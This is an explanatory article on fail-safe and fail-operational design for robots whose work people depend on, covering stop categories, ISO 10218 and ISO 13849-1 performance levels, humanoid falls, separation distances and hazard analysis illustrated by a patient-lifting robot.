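# Fail-safe design for robots with moral responsibilities, and its limits

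## What does fail-safe mean, and what responsibilities can a robot have?

In engineering, a fail-safe machine is one in which a failure leads to a state that does not cause harm. Such a machine may still fail often, but its designers have chosen in advance the state it will end up in. For most machinery, that state is stopped with the power off. If a saw's motor cuts out, for example, the carpenter's work is interrupted but nobody is endangered. Stopping is also safe for most industrial robots, because they have traditionally worked inside fenced cells, where a halted arm causes little harm beyond lost production.

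Robots now also work among people, and some do work that a person's safety depends on, such as driving passengers through traffic or moving a patient who cannot move alone. If such a robot stops, the person relying on it may be harmed. Designers therefore have to ask how it could fail without causing harm. Philosophers and lawyers ask who must answer for the harm when a robot does something that nobody foresaw. Both questions involve terms, above all "safe" and "responsible", that have narrower meanings in these fields than in ordinary speech.

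### The railway air brake

The classic fail-safe device is the automatic railway air brake, which George Westinghouse developed from a simpler brake he had patented in 1869. In the earlier "straight air" brake, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe to press the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose bursts, the air escapes and the train has no brakes. In the automatic brake, each car carries its own reservoir of compressed air, charged by a pipe that runs the length of the train. While the pressure in that pipe stays up, a valve on each car holds the brakes off. When the pressure falls, the valve lets air from the reservoir into the car's brake cylinder, which applies the brakes. The driver slows the train by letting air out of the pipe. A torn hose also lets air out, so the brakes go on without anyone having to notice the fault or decide what to do about it.

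That directness is part of the strict meaning of the term. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), a glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines a component as fail-safe for a given failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. A component does not qualify if its failure is made safe only by a backup system switching on. According to the glossary, the term is meaningful only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation, since a system can be fail-safe against some failures and have no protection against others.

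A sudden loss of pressure in a train's air brake pipe triggers emergency braking, but a slow leak may not. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, the brake pipe pressure on a parked train began to fall by about 1 psi a minute soon after the lead locomotive's engine shut down, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. Eight minutes later, pressure in the locomotive's own straight-air brake cylinders began to fall at the same rate. The train, parked on a slope of less than one per cent, ran away when the brake pipe pressure reached 32 psi.

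A safe condition also has to last. On 3 February 2019, a grain train of 112 cars was descending Field Hill in British Columbia too fast, at about −25 °C. The crew applied the emergency brakes, and the train stopped at 9:49 p.m. But air was leaking from the brake cylinders, which were in poor condition because of age and extreme cold, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB makes three recommendations to enhance safety of cold-weather train operations* (2022). The crew set valves on 84 cars to retain air pressure but applied no hand brakes. The board's full *Rail transportation safety investigation report R19C0015* says that the train began to roll at 12:42 a.m. with the emergency brakes still engaged. It reached 53 mph and derailed, killing the three members of a relief crew who had boarded about twenty minutes earlier. The brakes had outlasted their "grace period",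 the nuclear glossary's term for the time a safety function holds without anyone having to act.

### Safe states, risk and the causes of failure

A safe state is a condition that a system can reach and hold without unacceptable risk to people. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define it as a state in which the system poses no "unreasonable risk". This definition allows for some risk because some always remains, and people have to decide how much to accept.

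Iddir (2019), in *Glossary*, follows an industrial safety standard in defining a hazard as a potential source of damage, and risk as the probability of damage combined with its severity. A heavy load hanging from a crane is always a hazard, but the risk is high over a busy pavement and close to nil over an empty yard.

Makers of automated vehicles also use the term "minimal risk condition". The industry standard SAE J3016, as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a vehicle or its user may bring the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that brakes hard in its lane because it has lost contact with a remote driver has come to a stable stop, but the vehicle behind may run into it. Stolte and colleagues therefore distinguish a minimal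 risk condition from a safe state, since a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than people accept.

The right remedy for a failure depends on its cause. The International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia distinguishes random hardware failures, which result from physical wear and occur unpredictably, from systematic faults, which result from mistakes in specification or design. Engineers can estimate a rate for random failures by watching many copies of a part wear out, but a systematic failure has no comparable rate because it recurs whenever its conditions recur. The drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, in *Random Failure*, uses software bugs as the example. The fault is present from the start, and the failure occurs when some input activates it. Adding a second, identical unit is therefore a good defence against a worn bearing but a poor one against a bug, since both units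 contain the bug.

### Machines with no off state

An aircraft in flight cannot fail safely by stopping, as a train can. HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014), lecture slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute, uses a flying airplane as the example of a system for which stopping is catastrophic. Its designers have to make it fail-operational, meaning that it keeps performing its essential function after a failure. An airliner with two engines can fly on and land with one, as the engineering article *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) points out, whereas a single-engine plane loses all its propulsion if its engine fails. The same requirement applies to the electronics of fly-by-wire aircraft, in which no mechanical cable or hydraulic line joins the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*,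 uses these aircraft as an example of a service that has to be more reliable than any one of the components that provide it.

Ground vehicles can also need to keep operating after a failure. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) bases this requirement on whether switching the system off immediately brings it to a safe state. If it does not, redundant equipment has to take over the driving within the "fault-tolerant time interval", the time after which the failure becomes critical.

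Stolte and colleagues put these distinctions into a compact form. They give every combination of faults *f* a value *o(f)*:

- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides that function;
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

A system is fail-safe for the faults that score 0 and "fail-unsafe" for those that score −1. For faults that score 1, Stolte and colleagues call a system "fail-operational" only if it still performs at least as well as normal, and "fail-degraded" if it performs less well, like a car engine that can still get the car home at reduced speed. They report that Kopetz uses "fail-operational" more broadly, for any system that keeps up a minimal level of service. The broader usage suits robots with urgent work to do, because the work still gets done even if the robot finishes it slowly.

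The scheme labels a system only with respect to particular faults, and the label depends heavily on where one draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues take a car with electronic steering and two steering motors, one of which develops a fault and stops producing torque. Considered alone, that motor is fail-safe, because it doesn't push the wheels in any direction. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only part of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without the other motor, the same fault would leave a moving car that nobody can steer.

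### Giving a robot a responsibility

*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) notes that "responsible" comes from the Latin for being answerable, but people use the word for at least three things. The first is task responsibility, a duty to see that something happens or does not happen in the future, such as a night nurse's duty to keep a patient from falling. The second is answerability, which concerns harm already done. If the patient falls, the family may demand that the nurse justify what happened, or may blame the nurse for it. The nurse is answerable if the nurse is the proper target of that demand or blame. The third is liability, a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. For example, the hospital may have to pay compensation for the fall.

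A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. Porter and colleagues adopt the common view that people are answerable only for what they had some control over, and not for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance. Ignorance does not excuse someone who took too little care to find out. So a nurse whose patient falls during a wholly unforeseeable seizure may have failed at the task without being morally answerable for the fall. Criminal law, like moral judgement, tends to excuse a defendant who was not at fault. Under civil law, the hospital may still owe money for a fall that was nobody's fault.

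The claim that a robot has moral responsibilities can therefore mean either that people have given it a morally significant task or, more strongly, that it can fairly be blamed when the task goes wrong. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, in *Robots*, argue for a version of the weaker claim. They borrow the philosopher Michael Davis's definition of responsibility as a "domain of tasks (things that one is supposed to do)", and propose that a robot which handles a morally significant task should count as having "functional" responsibility for it, to a degree that depends on its abilities. Their model is aviation and other fields with strong safety records, where organisations assign responsibilities mainly so that people do the work properly and learn from errors, and only secondarily to decide whom to punish. They oppose the traditional view, which holds that a morally responsible agent is by definition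 open to praise and blame, and that a machine is not.

Fail-safe design is difficult here because a person depends on a task that the robot performs, whether or not anyone could sensibly blame a robot. A sceptic might reply that the duty stays with the hospital and that the robot is only the means of carrying it out, but would still agree with Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü on those facts. The sceptic's view has some merit. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü themselves record the worry that talk of responsible machines will tempt people to hand over their own responsibility, and they insist that a robot's functional responsibility does not reduce that of its engineers.

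### A patient halfway out of bed

A care robot lifting a frail patient from a bed into a wheelchair might detect a fault when the patient is in its arms and clear of the mattress. For example, the force reading from one arm might no longer match the load on that arm's motor. The robot could stop and lock its joints, which would leave the patient suspended until somebody came. It could let its joints go slack, as some machines do when they lose power, and drop the patient. Or it could continue to the chair or return to the bed, which would mean moving a frail patient with a machine that may be faulty.

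A train on level track can stop safely almost anywhere, but the lift has a safe state at the start, with the patient lying in bed, another at the end, with the patient sitting in the chair, and perhaps none in between. Whether it is safe to stop with the patient in the air depends on things outside the robot. If a nurse is in the next room, the patient may hang for a minute, frightened but unhurt. If the patient lives alone and it is two in the morning, the locked arms may hold perfectly for hours and the patient may come to serious harm in them. As with the slack steering motor, whether the failure counts as safe depends on what we include in the system. The arm alone has failed safely in both cases, but a system that includes the patient may not have.

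It is also hard to judge whether the robot should carry on, because it may be unable to tell what kind of fault it has. If one force sensor has worn out and an independent one still works, lowering the patient slowly is probably reasonable. But if the sensors disagree because of a mistake in the software that interprets both, the robot would be relying on readings that are wrong in the same way.

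A rule against harmful actions is not enough to make a robot fail-safe either. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, imagines a robot with a simple check that blocks any action on a forbidden list. The robot might then do nothing and wait for the situation to change, which is acceptable in some cases and wrong in others. If its programmers added "no action" to the list, the robot would have to find something else to do, which might also be forbidden. With the patient in mid-air, dropping them, stopping and continuing could all be forbidden.

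Simple fail-safe design assumes that a machine doing nothing does no harm. This assumption is easy to overlook with a fenced factory robot, which has only a duty of restraint towards people. It must not strike anyone, and it meets that duty completely by standing still. A duty of care requires the robot to achieve something, such as moving a patient safely from bed to a chair, and it cannot do that while stopped. Stopping mid-lift also does not undo what the robot has done, since the patient was safe in bed before the robot lifted them into the air.

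Stopping may still be the least bad choice, and it often will be when help is close by. But the designer has to show this for the particular patient and place, including how long the patient can safely hang and who will come to help.

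## How is a robot made to stop safely, and when is stopping dangerous?

On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan was giving trouble, so Robert Williams, aged 25, went to fetch parts from the storage racks by hand. He had climbed to the third level when the arm of a one-ton robotic transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that half an hour passed before anyone found his body. The vehicle stayed active while he was in the rack, and nothing made it stop for a person in its path.

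Fences became the normal precaution. Many have an interlocked gate, which cuts the robot's power when somebody opens it. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over such a fence to repair a robot and accidentally started it, and its arm killed him. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would have switched the robot off. Three years later, an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot crushed him. Posch notes that the operator had taken a week-long robotics course three weeks before. A fence protects people only while they stay outside it. When somebody has to go in to clean or make repairs, safety depends on how the robot stops.

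### Cutting the power, or braking first

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to rest, and then cuts it.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest in the same way but leaves the power on, so that the motors can go on holding it in position.

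Most industrial arms have brakes that a spring closes and an electric current holds open. A category 0 stop cuts the power, so the brakes clamp the joints wherever they are, just as they would in a power failure. Railway air brakes use the same principle, and very few parts have to be working for it to succeed. But the stop is abrupt, and it can shake a load loose or throw the arm off its programmed path. A category 1 stop is gentler, but it relies on the motors and controller to keep working until the arm has stopped. A category 2 stop relies on them for as long as the machine stands still, so the standard does not accept it for an emergency stop.

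A person triggers an emergency stop by hitting a red button after noticing that something is wrong. A protective stop happens automatically when a device, such as a gate switch or laser scanner, detects someone entering the danger zone. Only a protective stop could have helped Williams, who had his back to the machine.

### How often the stop itself may fail

If a stop button has only one contact and that contact welds shut, the button does nothing, and nobody finds out until an emergency. Designers therefore use two channels, each with its own contact, wire and relay, and either relay can cut the power alone. Current flows through both channels in normal running, so a broken wire stops the robot just as pressing the button does. A monitoring circuit compares the channels and blocks a restart if they differ.

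Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a check every 1,000 hours reveals any channel that has failed. The chance that a given channel fails between checks is about 1 in 100. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both do is about 1 in 10,000, or one double failure in 10 million hours. But if 2 per cent of failures have a common cause, such as water in the cabinet that holds both relays, that cause makes both channels fail together once in 5 million hours. This is twice as often as they fail together by coincidence, and a third channel in the same cabinet would do little to prevent it.

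The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by "performance level", from *a* to *e*. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to do its job.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
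| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

The two-channel button above, with a combined rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, falls within level *d*. The upper limit of that level is one dangerous failure per million hours, which is 114 years of continuous running for one machine. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day runs for 3.65 million hours a year, so at that limit a given safety function would fail dangerously three or four times a year somewhere in the fleet. Such a failure injures someone only if a person needs the function before anybody discovers the fault. These rates cover only random failures. ISO 13849-1 deals with systematic failures separately, through requirements on how engineers design and test the function.

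### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition required level *d* and a two-channel design for all safety functions. The February 2025 edition largely drops that requirement and gives each safety function its own default level, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A designer may choose a different level only after a more thorough risk assessment.

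The protective stop has a default of level *d* and the emergency stop only level *c*. The default is stricter for the protective stop because it may have to work every time somebody walks up to the robot, while the emergency stop is a backup for when other measures have failed. The standard also requires a reduced-speed function, again at level *d*, that limits the robot to 250 mm/s. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard now have their own class, for which level *b* is usually enough.

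Another addition is the "normal stop", used, for example, at the end of a shift. It has to bring the machine to rest safely, without letting go of a load. IBF Solutions explains that one purpose is to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an everyday off switch.

The new edition also includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for robots that work without fences. Designers can let a worker guide the arm by hand, or let the robot move freely only while people keep their distance, which is called speed and separation monitoring. They can also allow occasional contact between robot and worker but limit its force.

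The standard sets different contact limits for a body part that the robot clamps and one that it pushes aside, since a trapped hand cannot escape the pressure. Force limits matter most for broad surfaces such as a padded robot arm, and pressure limits for edges and points, which concentrate the same force on a small area. The 2016 specification set limits of 140 newtons for a clamped hand, about the weight of a 14 kg load, 280 newtons for a hand that the robot only pushes, and 65 newtons for the face.

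A robot arm that stays within these limits when its gripper holds a foam pad may exceed them when it holds a sheet of steel. ISO (2025) therefore dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the standard, reasoning that only a whole application can be collaborative. The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults, so it offers no contact limits for children or frail patients. On 7 September 2026 the EU published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, so regulators there now presume that a robot built to the standard meets the safety requirements it covers.

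### The distance a stop needs

Speed and separation monitoring works only if the robot begins to stop early enough. The minimum distance is the sum of everything that can close the gap between the moment a person comes too near and the moment the robot is still:

S = v_h (t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time t_r runs from detection until braking starts, and t_b is the braking time. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C, the intrusion allowance, is how far an arm or hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

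In an illustrative case, a person walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The reaction time is 0.1 s, and braking lasts 0.3 s at constant deceleration. The intrusion allowance is 0.2 m and the measurement uncertainty is 0.1 m.

- The person walks 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m.
- The robot moves 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before its brakes act.
- It then travels ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while braking, since its average speed during even braking is half its starting speed.
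- The allowances add 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30 m.

The total is 1.19 m, and more than half of it comes from the person's walking. Slowing the robot to 250 mm/s with the same deceleration cuts the distance only to about 0.61 m, because the person keeps walking and the allowances do not shrink. Doubling the robot's speed from 1.0 to 2.0 m/s raises the distance to 2.22 m. At 1.0 m/s, a slower sensor that raises the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.3 s adds 0.52 m, because both the robot and the person keep moving during the delay.

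The formula makes two assumptions that can fail in a busy workplace. The first is that people approach no faster than the speed used in the calculation. Someone running at 3 m/s needs a separation of 1.75 m, and at a shorter distance would reach the robot before it stopped. The second is that a robot can do no further harm once it has stopped. That is reasonable for an arm on a heavy base, but a two-legged robot can stop walking and then fall over.

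### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot stays up because its motors keep correcting its balance. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that a category 0 stop, which cuts the power, may do more damage on a walking humanoid than the hazard that prompted it, because the robot can no longer catch itself. Bivans works for FORT Robotics, which sells safety equipment for such machines, so he has a commercial interest in alternatives to a plain power cut, but the mechanics are not in dispute. Prather and Keller (2025) make the same point in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE. They put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that after a catastrophic failure it may trap whatever is underneath, "including pets, toddlers, or the elderly". A robot of that mass weighs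 about 650 newtons, more than four times the 2016 limit for a clamped hand.

A fall can also make the separation distance too short. The tip of a stiff 1.8 m pole toppling from upright can land 1.8 m away and hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A real robot would partly fold at the knees and hips, which would probably reduce its reach and speed. Still, a falling humanoid could easily reach a person standing 1.19 m away, which is a safe distance from an arm at the speeds worked out above.

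Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories. Its third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that Digit would fall if communication with the controller broke down, "creating new risks not previously accounted for". Fenced robot arms are ordinarily designed to stop when they lose a signal, but for a robot on legs, losing the signal led to a fall.

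Agility moved the safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to rest under control before cutting the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level *d*. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that at this level the chance of a dangerous failure in any hour is between 0.00001 and 0.0001 per cent.

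During a category 1 stop, however, the robot's battery, leg motors and balance software all have to keep working until it reaches a posture that it can hold without power. For those few seconds, balance has to be fail-operational. If the original fault is in a knee motor, the robot may be unable to make a controlled stop. Standing still is not a safe state either, because a humanoid uses its motors to stand and will eventually run out of battery. Its safe state, if it has one, is sitting, kneeling or lying down, and it needs a clear patch of floor to get there.

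### A standard still in draft

No published ISO standard covers this behaviour in a factory. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics* explained the gap when experts proposed such a standard. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and ISO 13482, for service robots, excludes industrial sites. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

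The proposal became ISO 25785-1. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that committee members had begun to comment on the text. Several rounds remain before publication. Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. Robots are arriving faster than the standard, and Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection of more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 alone.

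The draft applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots with any number of legs, including four, and wheeled machines that balance. The draft excludes robots that people ride or wear, robots that an operator steers continuously by remote control, road vehicles, and all non-industrial settings. ISO plans to develop a separate second part on fitting such robots into a particular workplace.

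Even the finished standard will not cover how a humanoid should stop beside a hospital patient. ISO points to ISO 13482 for such settings. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for instance to help an elderly person out of bed, and they consider this beyond the present rules for collaborative robots.

### Digit 5: design and certification

Every Digit humanoid robot that Agility Robotics had sent to customers by 2026 worked behind physical barriers. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (Agility Robotics, 15 September 2026) announced a fifth generation built to work without them. Agility uses "cooperative" safety to mean that a robot shares a space with people at a safe distance. This is a more modest aim than collaborative safety, which Melonee Wise, then at Agility, described to Tech Briefs as a person and a robot handling the same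 piece at the same time.

Digit 5 stands nearly six feet tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kg), almost twice the average that Prather and Keller give. Koetsier's *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026) describes a layered safety system in which software recognises people and triggers a stop or an evasive move, lights and sounds warn those nearby, and a separate safety controller acts as a backup. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that the robot may sit down to avoid a collision. This suits a robot like Digit 5 because it then has a much shorter distance to fall if the power fails.

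Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that the company is also adding safeguards from outside the robot through FORT Robotics, Bivans's firm. These include sensing that extends beyond the robot's own and a handheld device that lets a supervisor stop a Digit immediately. Sensors elsewhere in a building could, for example, detect someone walking behind a shelf where the robot cannot see them.

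All of this is the company's account of a robot that early customers will receive from mid-2027. Neither Koetsier nor Claims Journal reports that Digit 5 has been certified, which would mean that an independent body had examined the evidence and confirmed that the robot meets a named standard. Before the launch, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid was certified to operate outside a protected area. In June 2026 NVIDIA, which supplies the computer Digit uses to detect people, announced that it and Agility would check the robot's safety software against existing standards "before final third-party certification".

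Certifying the parts would not settle whether the whole robot is safe. An assessor can examine the controller under ISO 13849-1 today, but the standard for how a balancing robot should stop is still a draft. The detection software can also fail. Suppose, for illustration, that it misses one approaching person in 10,000 and that people approach a given robot 100 times a day. It would then miss someone every 100 days on average, and a controller at level *d* would not help, because it would receive no signal to stop. Agility Robotics acknowledges that it has to measure how often its AI models fail and watch for failures once the robots are at work. Such measurements from real workplaces would be better evidence than the 65,000 hours logged by earlier Digits, which worked behind barriers.

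### Actions that cannot stop halfway

Stopping even a robot arm on a fixed base can be dangerous. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, locking the brakes traps the hand. ISO 10218 therefore covers moving a robot without drive power, which lets rescuers push the arm away. If a stop cuts the current to an electromagnetic gripper holding a steel plate, the gripper drops the plate.

In computing, an operation is "atomic" if it either finishes or has no effect. For example, a bank's software can cancel a half-completed transfer and restore both balances. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions are not atomic, and that stopping one midway can create new risks. A robot that has poured half a ladle of molten metal into a mould cannot undo the pour, and freezing would leave the rest hanging over the floor. Similarly, a robot that freezes while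 lifting a patient out of bed could leave the patient suspended.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define in advance an approved exit for each point where a robot might have to break off its task. Some factories already have part of this in their control standards, or in valves that spring open or shut when power fails, but engineers should check whether these cover every case. They also need an exit for a robot that is working properly but loses its permission to act, for instance because a supervisor cancels the job. Finishing the movement may then be the safest option even though nobody has authorised it, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether permission to begin a lift includes permission to complete it.

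A humanoid moving a box might have several exits. Before it picks the box up, it can sit down. In mid-stride it has to finish the step, put the box on the floor and then sit. On a staircase it may have nowhere to sit, so its only exit is the next landing. After a fault, the robot has to be able to keep working for the longest stretch between exits. If reaching the landing takes eight seconds, power, balance and grip all have to last eight seconds, whatever has broken. Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing this by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. If the robot cannot last until the next exit, the designer can add backup equipment, shorten the stretch or keep the robot off the stairs.

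## What must be done before a robot is put to work?

Designers have to work out what might interrupt a robot's task before they can plan how it should exit the task partway through. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, they first define what the machine is for and where people will use it. They then identify the hazards, remove as many as they can by changing the design, add safeguards against the rest, and warn users about any remaining risk. Design changes are the most reliable of these measures, since a robot too weak to hurt anyone needs no guard. Guards are less reliable because they can break, and warnings are weaker still because they work only if people read and remember them. Engineers also have to check the finished robot, explain in writing why they think it is safe, and monitor it in use.

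### Defining the job

A robot can be safe only for a particular task in a particular place. For the care robot that lifts patients from bed to wheelchair, the designer might specify patients between 40 and 120 kg, one model of bed, a dry and level floor, and a nurse who can reach the bedside within two minutes. Each limit leaves the designer fewer hazards to plan for, but someone then has to keep to it. If the hospital cuts its night staff from three nurses to one, the two-minute limit may no longer hold, and the robot may become unsafe even though none of its parts have changed.

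Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* on a workshop where 30 specialists compared their experience of such machines. They find the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can control the surroundings as well as the robot. They regard such limits on a robot's surroundings as sensible engineering. A house is harder to specify, since it may contain children and pets as well as the adult who bought the robot. One of their cases is Care-O-bot, a domestic robot whose users can combine its built-in actions into new behaviours, so its job can change after delivery. Researchers examined its decision rules by model checking, in which software explores every state that a mathematical model of the rules can reach. They also provided support for checking the behaviours users add.

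### Finding the hazards

A common starting point is failure modes and effects analysis, which the US military formalised in the late 1940s. Engineers list the robot's parts, the ways each can fail, and the effects of each failure. The force sensor in an arm that lifts patients, for example, might lose its signal or freeze at its last reading. A lost signal is easy to detect, and the controller can respond by lowering the patient. A frozen reading is more dangerous because it looks normal. If the patient begins to slip, the controller still receives the old reading and does nothing. The engineers score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and work on those with the highest scores first.

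These scores are partly opinion. In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021) separately ranked requirements, including safety and reliability, for six classes of robot. Their rankings differed according to their perspectives and experience, and they recommend that people from several disciplines make such assessments together. For a patient lift, the team should include a nurse, who will know that frightened patients grab the bed rail.

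A fault tree starts from the harm, such as a patient's fall, and works back to its causes. The analyst separates events that could cause the harm alone from those that could cause it only in combination. Suppose that a patient slips off the robot's arms once in a million lifts. The patient also falls if the lifting motor loses power and the brake fails to hold. If each failure happens once in 10,000 lifts, and they are independent, they coincide once in 100 million. Slipping then accounts for about 99 per cent of the risk, so a second brake would make almost no difference, but raised edges on the arms might reduce the risk.

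As engineers ordinarily use them, both methods look for things that break. A robot can also hurt someone while every part works as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first state the losses and hazards they want to avoid. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what: the nurse instructs the controller, the controller drives the motors, and sensors send information back. In the third step they take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "stop" during a patient lift, they might write:

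- **Missing when needed:** the patient's arm is caught in the bed rail and the robot goes on lifting.
- **Given when harmful:** the robot stops with the patient in the air and nobody close enough to help.
- **Wrong time or order:** the controller cuts the motor power before the brakes have closed, and the patient drops several centimetres.
- **Too short or too long:** the robot starts moving again while a nurse is still freeing the patient's arm, or it stays locked after the nurse has told it to lower the patient.

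In the fourth step, analysts ask how each of these could happen. For example, a patient might be left hanging after a cough because the cough makes the measured force jump and the software treats any sudden jump as a collision. The sensor has measured correctly and the software has followed its specification, so a list of broken parts would not reveal the problem.

One remedy would be to forbid the controller to stop the robot in mid-air unless somebody can reach the patient in time. But a patient whose arm is caught in the rail needs the robot to stop at once. The controller therefore has to distinguish a cough from a trapped arm, and the designer may have to put a pressure sensor on the rail.

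STPA is based on STAMP, a broader accident model that can also describe groups of machines. Omnex's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of AV Fleets* (2026) applies STAMP to automated vehicles at intersections where the infrastructure has failed, and includes fallback rules for when an expected response does not arrive. STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on how well the analysts' diagram matches the real system. Engineers can use STPA alongside a fault tree.

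### Removing a hazard or guarding against it

The surest way to prevent a robot from dropping a patient is to avoid lifting the patient. Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed launched in Japan in 2014, splits lengthwise, and one half becomes a wheelchair with the person still on it. If the power failed halfway through, the person would still be on a supported surface.

ISO 13482 is the standard for personal care robots, and Resyone was among the first products certified under it. The 2014 edition covers mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants such as powered leg supports, and machines that carry people. It follows the order of measures in ISO 12100 and addresses hazards that matter especially around untrained people, including battery charging, navigation errors and people failing to notice the robot. It also requires that wrong decisions by the robot not create an unacceptable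 risk of harm. Designers can make such decisions rarer or limit the damage they do, and must use risk assessment to determine how far to go.

The 2014 edition excludes medical devices, toys, flying robots and any robot that travels faster than 20 km/h. Whether a patient lift counts as a medical device depends on the country and on the purpose for which its maker sells it, so its designer has to establish early which rules apply.

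If the robot does have to lift people, the designer adds safeguards. Ordinary patient hoists commonly have a manual control that lets a carer lower the patient after a power failure, and a robot could have one too. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists what developers should record for any measure that aims at a safe state. For the lift, the entries might read:

| What to record | Example for the patient lift |
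|---|---|
| Trigger | The two arms' force readings disagree by more than 10 per cent |
| Response time | 0.2 seconds |
| State to reach | Patient on the bed or chair, whichever is nearer, with the motors off |
| Reliability | No more than one failure in 10,000 demands |
| Acceptable damage on the way | A bruise, but not a fall |

Without an entry for acceptable damage, the team cannot decide whether a fast, jolting descent is better than a slow one, though such an entry may look callous. A printed warning to keep a nurse nearby comes last, and it should not replace a safeguard that the designer could have built. The patient may be unable to read the warning, and a busy nurse may forget it.

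### What a second channel adds

Suppose that the emergency lowering system has two channels, and either can bring the patient down alone. Each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which somebody needs the system to work. If the channels are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 1,000,000. But suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flat shared battery. The chance of losing both is then

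P = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The probability of a double failure is then about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times what it would be if the failures were independent. With one demand a day, a double failure would happen on average every 54 years instead of every 2,700. Almost all of the risk comes from failures with a shared cause. Reducing their share of all failures from 5 to 2.5 per cent, for example by using separate batteries and cable routes, would nearly halve the risk. Engineers usually estimate this share from checklists and past experience, so the results are much less certain than they look.

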